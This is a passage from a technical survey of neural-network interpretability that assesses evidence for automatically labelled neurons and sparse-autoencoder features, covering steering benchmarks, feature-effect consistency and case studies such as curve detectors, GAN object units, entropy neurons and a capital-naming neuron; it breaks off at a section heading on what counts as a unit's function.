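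The simulation scores have a similar weakness. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that Bills and colleagues described, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Predicting 1 for every token in the five strongest excerpts and 0 everywhere else gave 0.227. This comparison favored the simple rule, because GPT-4 was not told which excerpts were the strongest. Still, it shows that a simulator can score relatively well by distinguishing strong excerpts from weak ones, without identifying which words in them activate the neuron.

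The language models may not have used these shortcuts. When Chen removed the clues in the marks, one Llama scorer's accuracy changed by only 0.001. A better check is to swap the labels between features. In a simulation test on ordinary text, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given swapped ones, so the labels did contain information about activations. Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the label, because a score of 0.84 means little if counting marks gives 0.97.

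Comparing scores between studies is also risky. van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of text, examples, labelling model and wording together explained more of the variation in scores than the type of sparse autoencoder did, for all four scoring methods they tested. For simulation scores in the smaller of their two models, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. For three of the four methods, the ten features with the best-scoring labels under one set of examples overlapped with the top ten under another set about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picks a few features to study because their labels score well may therefore be picking them almost at random. Fuzzing scores also changed considerably when the researchers reworded a label without changing its meaning.

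### Newer description tools

Several recent tools test labels while writing them. A simple method is to write several labels and keep the one that best predicts the activations. In the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, labels that another group had produced this way passed the input test for 90% of the Llama neurons, up from 86%. *SAGE* (2025) describes an agent that proposes several explanations of a learned feature, tests them on the model and revises them, which should help with features that respond to more than one thing. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses measured activations as feedback to train a model that writes labels. All three methods check labels only against activations, not against the unit's effect on the output.

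Other tools describe a unit without looking at its activating examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to put a feature's internal representation directly into words. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe their own features and the causal structure of their own activations. With tens of thousands of training examples, a model generally explained itself better than a different model could, even a considerably more capable one. But the answers used for training came from existing interpretability methods, so a model can learn to repeat those methods' mistakes as fluently as their correct results.

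## Do learned features close the gap?

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study learned features, which are directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a layer. These features tend to have clearer activation patterns than neurons, so they are easier to name. But a sparse autoencoder normally learns from activations alone, so the name may still describe only what activates the feature.

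### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the list x of a layer's activations into a longer list a, with one activation for each learned feature. The decoder then rebuilds the original list from a:

a = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · a + b_dec

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, W and b are learned weights and constants, and σ is a function such as the ReLU that leaves most features at 0. Training minimises

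‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the most active features and set the rest to 0. The dictionary is usually large. For example, one autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma-2-2B uses 65,536 features to represent the 2,304 numbers in a layer.

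A feature's encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder weights determine the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations. The two can differ even in a perfect autoencoder. Suppose a dog adds (1, 0) to the activations in a layer of two units, and grass adds (0.6, 0.8). If the dog feature's encoder weights were also (1, 0), the feature would fire at 0.6 for a lawn with no dog. Encoder weights of (1, −0.75) give 1 for a dog and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the lawn. The dog feature therefore reads from the second unit but doesn't write to it. For this kind of reason, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat the encoder as a detector and take the decoder's direction as the feature itself.

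Neither set of weights depends on what later layers do. As with h3 in the small dog network, the same feature could have a large effect on the output or none, and the autoencoder would be the same.

### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what activates a feature separately from what the feature does. They first listed the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it acted on the output directly. They then took sentences that strongly activate the feature and found the token with the highest activation in each one. The input score is the share of these tokens that are also on the list of 20.

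For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raised the feature to a very high activation. They then found the token from the list that the model ranked highest and calculated

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature raised minus P without it. If raising the feature makes one of its own tokens the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

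The researchers scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near 0. In the last third the pattern reversed, and between these two regions both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

A feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. It fires on the word "primary", and the top tokens on its list are all forms of that word. Raising it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary, and raising it further made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The top tokens on its list are forms of "hair", and raising it to a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

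The "primary" feature does have an effect, though. As Arad and colleagues point out, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a natural next word. The feature seems to represent the word that has just occurred, and later layers seem to use it to predict what follows. So a feature with a low output score doesn't promote the words on its own list, but it may still affect the output in other ways. Similarly, a feature with an input score of 0 may still have a clear activation pattern, such as firing consistently on words that tend to come before "hair".

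### Steering towards a concept

If a feature's name describes what it does, raising the feature should make the model write about the named concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a large scale. For each of several layers, it took 500 concepts from the automated labels of learned features, so every concept came with a feature to steer. It compared steering these features with asking for the concept in the prompt and with methods that learn from labelled examples. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

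Learned features did poorly at steering and at detecting whether a text contained the concept. Arad and colleagues suspected that the choice of features partly explained this, and repeated the steering test using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The table gives the scores for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
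| LoReFT (a learned edit to the activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction learned from examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Learned features, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Learned features, as tested by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

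Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the comparison is with the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. They suggest that the two unfiltered runs gave different scores because the instructions differed or the judge is unstable. The filtered scores are also averages over only the concepts whose features passed the filter, whereas the other methods were scored on every concept.

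*From Input to Output* (2026) takes this into account by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts kept. Its filter uses descriptions of both what activates a feature and what the feature changes in the output. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, the area under the curve was 30.5% larger with this filter than with the output-score filter, and the improvement over no filter was 23.2%. If both figures refer to the same area, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter. Evidence about the output seems to help in choosing features, but probably by less than the headline figure.

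Jørgensen and Hansen place more of the blame on the labels. They took theirs from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, instead of having a language model write them. For each feature, they measured how much of each post it fired on and found the tag that this measure predicted best, then kept the 50 best matches. With tags from several of the forums, features of Gemma-2-9B steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. When they raised an "alcohol" feature and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then advised drinking responsibly.

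Their method also used the output score as a filter, but leaving it out made only a modest difference. The researchers were surprised that good evidence about when a feature fires was enough to find features with matching effects. This counts against a sharp division between features that respond to the input and features that affect the output. But they kept only the best matches from a huge number of possible pairs, and the labels were simple topics, which also made prompting work better. Their method did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. The result shows that some features have the effects their labels suggest, but not that a typical feature does.

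### Does a feature have the same effect every time?

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the results. They studied one layer about halfway through Gemma-2-2B, with three types of sparse autoencoder. For each prompt on which a feature was active, they rebuilt the layer's activations with and without the feature, then ran the rest of the model on both versions. The effect is a list with one number for every token:

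effect = scores without the feature − scores with the feature

Both sets of scores come from the autoencoder's reconstructed activations, so its reconstruction errors don't count as effects of the feature. Removing a feature always changes the layer's activations along the feature's fixed decoder direction, so if the effect on the output points in different directions on different prompts, the difference must come from the later layers.

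Hoang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature, using terms from programming. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. If removing a value-like feature always lowers only the score of "France", the effects all point the same way and the cosine between any two is 1. If removing a copying feature lowers the score of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another, the two effects are at right angles and their cosine is 0, even though the feature did the same job both times.

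The researchers looked for value-like features by searching for a set that could change the country a model gives for a city without changing other facts about the city. They looked for pointer-like features using four tasks: copying a word, looking up a label, completing a rule with made-up words, and translating a word (which mixes the two kinds). They kept the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all the prompt formats. Removing nine of these features together reduced accuracy on the label task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

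The table combines the results for the three types of autoencoder. It includes a value-like feature only if that feature had at least eight usable prompts, and it counts a pointer-like feature once for each task in which it was selected.

| Pattern of effects across prompts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Spread over a few directions | 3 (1%) | 2,032 (19%) |
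| Two opposite directions, or several separate ones | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31%) | 2,589 (24%) |
| No pattern fitted | 159 (67%) | 5,960 (56%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Pointer-like and value-like features very rarely had a single consistent effect. This makes sense for pointer-like features, because the right answer changes from prompt to prompt. The effects of value-like features more often stayed within a few directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for France might favour rival countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

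These figures may exaggerate the inconsistency. With one type of autoencoder, the search for value-like features selected 12,900, a fifth of the dictionary, and many of these may have little to do with countries. The researchers also scaled all effects to the same length before comparing them, so features that hardly matter counted as much as important ones, and their tiny effects may look inconsistent because of noise. The pointer-like features are harder to dismiss, since removing them together badly damaged most of the tasks. Still, these results all come from one layer of one fairly small model, with at most 64 prompts per feature.

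A feature can have a consistent function even if its effect on the output varies. For example, a feature might copy the word that followed the current word the last time it appeared, and so promote a different word on every prompt. Neither a list of promoted words nor a fixed steering direction could express that function. Output-based descriptions, like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues generate from such lists, will work best for features that always promote the same words.

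### Predicting effects before intervening

Testing every feature by intervention takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have tried to predict which features will steer well. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, studied 300 features in each of four language models. Duan added each feature's direction to the activations in many contexts and measured stability and side effects. Stability is how closely the effects in different contexts line up with their average, from 0 to 1. Side effects are the number of later features that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the output.

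Duan then predicted both from information available before any intervention, such as how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, how often it fires together with other features, and how strongly it would affect the output directly. These predictions were better than ones based only on how often or how strongly a feature fires. To see whether they help in practice, Duan picked new features, some predicted to steer cleanly and others messily, and tested them on new text. Higher stability and fewer side effects are better.

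| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Side effects, predicted clean | Side effects, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The method improved stability in the two smallest models but not in the other two. In Llama it reduced side effects by about a quarter. The reduction in Gemma was very small, and the clean and messy features there also differed slightly in the size of their effects. The most useful predictor varied from model to model, so there doesn't seem to be one property that makes a feature steer cleanly. The low stability in Gemma and Llama, even for features that the method predicted would be clean, is also consistent with what Hoang and colleagues found by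 removing features. (The models' activations differ in scale but Duan's push was always the same size, so the levels are only roughly comparable.)

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predicted which features would be harder to steer. They raised refusal-related features until the model's refusal rate on 100 safety-related requests rose by 10 percentage points, and recorded how strong the push had to be. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need a weaker push. The rank correlation was −0.546 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and −0.288 in a layer of Gemma-2-2B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and mostly weaker in the deepest layers they tested. The correlation helped to rank features but not to predict the strength each one needed.

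Their explanation would limit what steering can tell us about a single feature. If the directions of two features have a cosine of 0.5, pushing the activations by 10 along the first also pushes them by 5 along the second. A feature in a crowded part of the dictionary may therefore be easy to steer because steering it also pushes the activations along its neighbours' directions. If so, the increase in refusals comes from the whole group and doesn't justify naming one feature "refusal". In GPT-2 small, Duan found that features with close neighbours also tended to disturb more of the later features, as this explanation would predict.

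One reason for crowding is feature splitting, where an autoencoder divides one concept among several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied methods that steer with many features at once, chosen by how differently they fire on good and bad examples. Replacing half of the top 100 features with random ones from further down the ranking sometimes improved steering. Choosing close neighbours of the top features gave fairly regular gains, mostly of 0 to 3 percentage points and at most 4.5. A concept can therefore be spread over several learned features, as it can over several neurons, and the features with the strongest activation evidence don't always have the most effect.

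### How much better are they than random directions?

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether standard tests can show that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses. They began with artificial activations built from known features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four types of autoencoder on this data and counted how many of the true directions each one found.

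When all the directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data but found almost none of the true directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features active, found 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as the researchers expect in real models, the fourth type found 43% and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common directions. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well using the wrong directions. The test may be harder than finding features in a real model, because it packs 32 random directions into each dimension, and real features may be arranged in a way that makes them easier to find.

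They also compared ordinary and partly random autoencoders on causal editing, using real activations. They replaced the activations of some features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and used training to select which features to change. The edit should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changed and how often the others stayed the same.

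| Autoencoder | Causal editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting points | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.63 |

The directions in the second row, the most striking result, are less random than they sound. Training could move them by up to 37 degrees, enough for a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so the restriction left plenty of room for learning. The fully random versions are a better baseline, and they did clearly worse. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would never change the intended fact and would always preserve the others. Measured from that score, random decoder directions achieved roughly a third to a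 half of the improvement that trained ones did.

Training therefore produces features that are better for changing the output. But a good score on causal editing is weak evidence for any particular feature, since a trained selection from more than 70,000 random directions also works to some extent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

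The features also depend on chance. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learned substantially different features, although each set of features covered a similar space. This supports Joshi and colleagues' point that another dictionary might describe a layer equally well.

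### Learning from contributions

An autoencoder doesn't have to learn from activations. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, trained one on how much each unit contributes to the output. The simplest measure of a contribution is

contribution = activation · slope of the output with respect to that activation

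This is 0 for both dog detectors in the small dog network, because the capped score has no slope on a dog photo. The researchers mainly used Integrated Gradients, which avoids this problem by averaging the slope as the input rises from 0 to its full value. As h1 and h3 rise together from 0 to 1, the score climbs until each reaches one half and then stays at 1. The average slope for each is one half, so h1 and h3 each get a contribution of 0.5. The grass detector h2 gets 0.

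The contributions add up to the dog score of 1, and they separate h2 from the dog detectors even if every dog stands on grass. But h1's contribution of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing h1 would lower the score, since h3 alone is enough.

Melander and colleagues calculated contributions for the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 photos, using the score of the class the network ranked first. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the positive contributions. Each feature it learned, which they call a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute to the output together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in the best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected accuracy on others. Across classes, they could destroy recognition of a class by removing fewer channels when they chose the channels by contributions rather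 than activations.

The modes also matched classes more closely than features learned from activations did. This is partly a result of the method, which measures contributions to the score of the predicted class, and that class is usually the correct one. The removal experiment is better evidence because it tests whether the chosen channels matter to the class, not just whether they are active for it.

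To name a mode, the researchers mapped which pixels affect the output through its channels. For two modes related to violins, the maps highlighted details such as shiny wood and hands, including in photos of other classes. The maps are more informative than whole photos because they leave out whatever excites the channels without affecting the output through them.

The method also did better than activations in a vision transformer, although removing channels was less effective there than in ResNet-50. For language models, Melander and colleagues have so far studied only how the method scales. Choosing the output may be harder for a language model, because it predicts a new word at every position, and a unit that contributes to one word may not contribute to the next.

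## Which units have been explained convincingly?

Researchers have studied a few units far more closely than the thousands they label automatically. The best examples are a family of curve detectors in an image classifier, groups of units that produce objects in an image generator, neurons that regulate a language model's confidence, and a neuron that helps a language model name capital cities. In each case, the evidence goes beyond a list of the inputs that activate the units most strongly, but it supports different claims for different units.

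### Curve detectors

Ten neurons in an early layer of Inception-V1 respond to curved lines and edges, each at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) claims that curves themselves activate these neurons, not something that accompanies curves. It also claims that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve, have no other meaningful role, and together cover all orientations.

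Much of the work concerns one neuron, 3b:379, which is active on about 11% of inputs. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. To find out what in a photo had activated it, the researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer had added to the neuron's total. They then made images of what those units were responding to, which showed curves.

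Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The sample covered the whole range of activations, and the images with strong activations were reliably curves. But strong activations are rare, and most of the images with curves in the full dataset probably activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The researchers therefore measured how much each kind of image adds to the neuron's total activation, and found that curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. They attributed the other 45% to labelling errors and noise, and did find faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. Still, that is a lot to explain in this way, and it is the weakest part of the case that the neuron has no other role.

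The tests with drawn curves are stronger evidence than the tests with photos, because a curve in a photo may belong to an object, such as a clock, that the neuron is responding to instead. Some simple drawings activated the curve detectors up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photos. Colour made little difference. Sharp corners activated the detectors less, but activation rose as the researchers rounded the corners into curves. When they rotated a photo, one detector's activation fell as that of the detector for the next orientation rose.

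The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and that the ten neurons leave gaps at some orientations. Units that respond to two orientations partly fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders find more curve detectors in the gaps, so the family probably includes detectors that are not single neurons.

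This case stands out because the researchers also worked out how the network detects curves. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from an earlier, simpler curve detector to a full one with the same orientation. These weights form a 5 × 5 grid, one for each nearby position in the image. The positive weights lie along an arc, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that line up to form a longer one. The weights from earlier detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. The researchers saw no sign in the weights that anything other than curves activates the full detector, though they did not understand many of the smaller weights.

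Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building their own curve detectors. According to Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter adds that one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the original network, and that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations much as the natural ones do. This is very good evidence that the algorithm the researchers describe is enough to detect curves. But the artificial neurons handled colours and textures less well, so the original network must do something more.

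Most of this evidence concerns what activates the neurons and how the network computes their activations. Olah and colleagues cite the outgoing weights, which lead to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as evidence of what the neurons do. These weights show that later units receive input from the curve detectors, but not how much the classifier's answers depend on them, since other units might carry the same information. None of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* involves removing the detectors and checking whether the answers change. Olah does report such a test for a unit that detects heads and necks facing right. With that unit removed, the network misclassified animals facing right.

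### Units that draw trees and doors

An image generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network turns random numbers into pictures while a second network is trained to tell them from real photos. If a unit in the generator is active wherever a tree will appear, it may help produce the tree, or it may only reflect what other units have determined. *GAN Dissection* (2018) examines whether such units cause the objects or merely correlate with them.

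Bau and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), tested what units do in a generator trained on pictures of churches. They matched units to objects with an overlap score like the one in Network Dissection, then switched off larger and larger sets of tree units. The pictures had fewer and smaller trees, but the buildings stayed the same. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the generator filled in plausible walls and windows. This is what we would expect if the units helped to produce trees and did little else.

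They also tried the reverse, taking the 20 units most specific to doors and switching them on at chosen places. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but nearly impossible to add to a tree or the sky.

The 20 units seem to be sufficient for a door only where the surroundings suit one, since switching them on in the middle of the sky fails to produce one. Similarly, raising p in max(0, p + q − 1) has an effect only if q is already active. But the failure may show only that later layers can't handle an off-distribution state, because the generator probably never activates its door units in the middle of the sky by itself.

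*GAN Dissection* also describes units that match visible flaws in the pictures. Ablating these units removed the flaws and made the pictures look much better. This is stronger evidence than most ablation results, because general damage to a network rarely improves its output.

Removing and adding objects tests what the units do more directly than anything in the curve study. But the results are for groups of units, so they don't show what any one of the 20 door units contributes, or how later layers turn those units' activations into a door.

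### Neurons that regulate confidence

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in the last layer of a language model that seems to affect how certain the model's predictions are, rather than which words they favour. They were looking at neurons with unusually large weights, because training penalises large weights and so should keep them only where they are useful. This neuron had the most even effect on word scores of any neuron in the model. When the researchers fixed its activation at higher values, the model's predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct word hardly changed.

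They called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next words, so it is 0 if one word gets all the probability.

The neuron acts through LayerNorm, which rescales the model's running total. Suppose the running total consists of two numbers, s and z, and the scores depend only on s. Leaving out some details of LayerNorm, let the gap between the scores of two words be

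gap = 5 · s / √(s² + z²)

If s is 3 and z is 0, the gap is 5, which makes the first word about 148 times as likely as the second. If a neuron then adds 4 to z, the size of the total rises from 3 to 5 and the gap falls to 3, so the first word is only about 20 times as likely as the second. The neuron has lowered the model's confidence by changing z, which affects the scores only through the size. If we held the size at 3, the gap would stay at 5, so the neuron's direct effect is 0.

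Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that real entropy neurons work this way. GPT-2 small turns a running total of 768 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens, and about a dozen directions in the total have almost no effect on the scores. The entropy neurons write almost entirely to those directions. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with LayerNorm free to adjust and once with its scale held fixed. They then calculated

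share of the effect through LayerNorm = 1 − direct effect / total effect

For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, about 80% of the effect went through LayerNorm. In the Pythia and Gemma models, only 30% to 40% did, so the account is less complete for those models.

This experiment goes further than an ordinary ablation because it tests how the neuron produces its effect. It also shows a limit of output-based labels like those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For an entropy neuron, the list of promoted words would contain whichever words happened to have the largest of many tiny effects.

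The examples that activate an entropy neuron most strongly would probably also mislead people about what it does. Stolfo and colleagues chose these neurons by their weights and did not test this, but they did study when the neurons are active. In one experiment they gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The model is normally very confident the second time, because it can copy. One entropy neuron became much more active during the repetition and made the model less sure of the copy. When the researchers stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by up to 70%. For phrases that repeat naturally in ordinary text, the largest fall was about 20%. A person who saw only examples of repetition might call this a "repeated text" neuron and assume that it helps the model copy.

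This seems to be a form of hedging. The neuron slightly increases error when the model is right, but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong.

The researchers also traced part of the neuron's activation to induction heads, which are attention heads that detect and continue repeated text. Switching off the most important one lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4. Replacing that head's output with its average output on repeated text left the activation at about 8, so the neuron seems to respond to a general sign that text is repeating rather than to the particular words.

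Another neuron, in Pythia-410M, shows that even a clear direct effect can be misleading. Its outgoing weights lower the scores of common words and raise those of rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the ordinary frequencies of words, not further away as the weights alone might suggest, because the model on average predicts common words more often than they occur.

Gurnee and colleagues warned that setting a neuron's activation to a fixed value doesn't prove that the model normally uses the neuron to regulate confidence, and in some cases raising the activation lowered entropy. The later experiments with repeated text partly address this concern because they start from activations that occur normally. But entropy is only a rough measure of confidence, and the tests cover next-word prediction, not tasks such as answering questions.

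### A neuron that helps to name capitals

Arora and colleagues started from a behaviour and searched for the neurons behind it. Their method, called RelP, gives each neuron a score:

attribution = (activation on this input − activation on a contrasting input) · slope

The slope is how much the output would change with the neuron's activation in a simplified version of the model, which holds several quantities constant at their values for the current input. For example, the original model's neurons use the function x · σ(x). If σ(x) is 0.9 on this input, the simplified version uses 0.9x. The simplified method needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the version of Integrated Gradients in the same study, and it found better circuits. The researchers ran their final tests on the original model, so a bad approximation would show up in the results.

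The quantities that RelP holds fixed include the scale that normalisation applies. RelP therefore leaves out the route through which entropy neurons have most of their effect, and would probably give them low scores even if they mattered.

The first test was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". The researchers kept the neurons with the highest attribution, set all others to their average activations, and measured the gap between the scores of the two verbs:

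faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit − gap with everything ablated) / (gap in the full model − gap with everything ablated)

If the gap is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit left intact, faithfulness is 0.9. A second test ablates the circuit and keeps the rest, which should destroy the behaviour if the circuit is complete. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to score almost perfectly on both tests. This is the evidence that the computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with learned features.

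Circuits were about 100 times smaller when the researchers defined neurons as the activations inside a layer, where each neuron has its own activation function, than when they defined them as the layer's outputs. The BERT "neurons" that Bolukbasi and colleagues found no easier to interpret than random directions were layer outputs.

Arora and colleagues then studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, the method found 257 neurons with high attribution in the chat version of the model. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this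 changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The most important neuron in the "say a capital" group has an automatically generated description of what activates it, "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. This shows that the model's answer can depend on a single neuron, and that the model has worked out the state before it names the capital. In contrast, Huang and colleagues had found no task in which changing one neuron changed GPT-2 XL's answer as expected.

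The name "say a capital" is still more specific than the evidence. The result fits a neuron that promotes capitals of any kind, one that promotes only capitals of American states, or one that suppresses the name of the state, which would otherwise be the natural answer. Questions about the capitals of countries would help distinguish these possibilities, as would questions whose correct answer is the state.

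### How typical are these units?

The table shows the main evidence for each kind of claim.

| Units | What activates them | How the network computes them | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | Photos sorted by hand, drawn curves | Weights read and rebuilt by hand | Outgoing weights |
| Tree and door units | Overlap with objects in the picture | Not the aim of the tests | Removing and adding objects |
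| Entropy neurons | Activations on repeated text | Partly traced to induction heads | Ablation with LayerNorm free and fixed |
| "Say a capital" neuron | Automatic description | Traced connections | Changing its activation on 50 questions |

I find the entropy neuron account the most convincing on what units do, and the curve detector account the most convincing on what activates them and how. Both accounts led to predictions that could easily have failed. If the researchers had misread the weights, the artificial curve detectors would not have worked. If entropy neurons acted on words directly, fixing LayerNorm's scale would have made little difference. It also helped that the results were easy to check, since anyone can draw a curve, see whether a tree is missing or look up a capital.

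None of these units came from a random sample. Cammarata and colleagues chose curves partly because they are easy to draw and because the neurons are only a few layers from the input. Bau and colleagues chose the units that best matched an object. The entropy neurons stood out because of their weights, and the six that Stolfo and colleagues compared with random neurons are only 0.2% of the 3,072 in their layer of GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues report that most of the other neurons with large weights were relatively uninteresting. In the capitals study, the explanation leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons that passed the test of importance.

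Estimates of how many units people could explain vary widely. Olah wrote in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons in Inception-V1 quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. This was the team's own judgement, and probably few of those neurons had been studied as closely as the curve detectors. Gurnee and colleagues compared language models that differed only in their random starting point, and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. The remaining neurons may still be explainable, but explaining them would tell us little about other models.

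The explanations also took different amounts of work. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week and spent months on it. They say that the basics were clear at first glance, and that optimised images and dataset examples together are strong evidence of what a neuron does. That may often be true of early layers in image networks, but the same approach would probably have been misleading for the entropy neurons. The newer methods find important neurons with much less labour, though people still chose the 23 neurons and grouped them by hand.

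The ten curve detectors are also nearly the same circuit at different angles, so understanding one makes the rest much easier to understand. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces the work by a factor of about 50. Other concepts may lack it, and Shah asks whether language models have anything similar.

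## What evidence should count as knowing what a unit does?

The evidence about the entropy neurons mainly concerns what they do, while the evidence about the curve detectors mainly concerns what activates them. Whether either kind of evidence shows a unit's function depends partly on what a function is, and philosophers have given two main answers.

### Contribution and purpose

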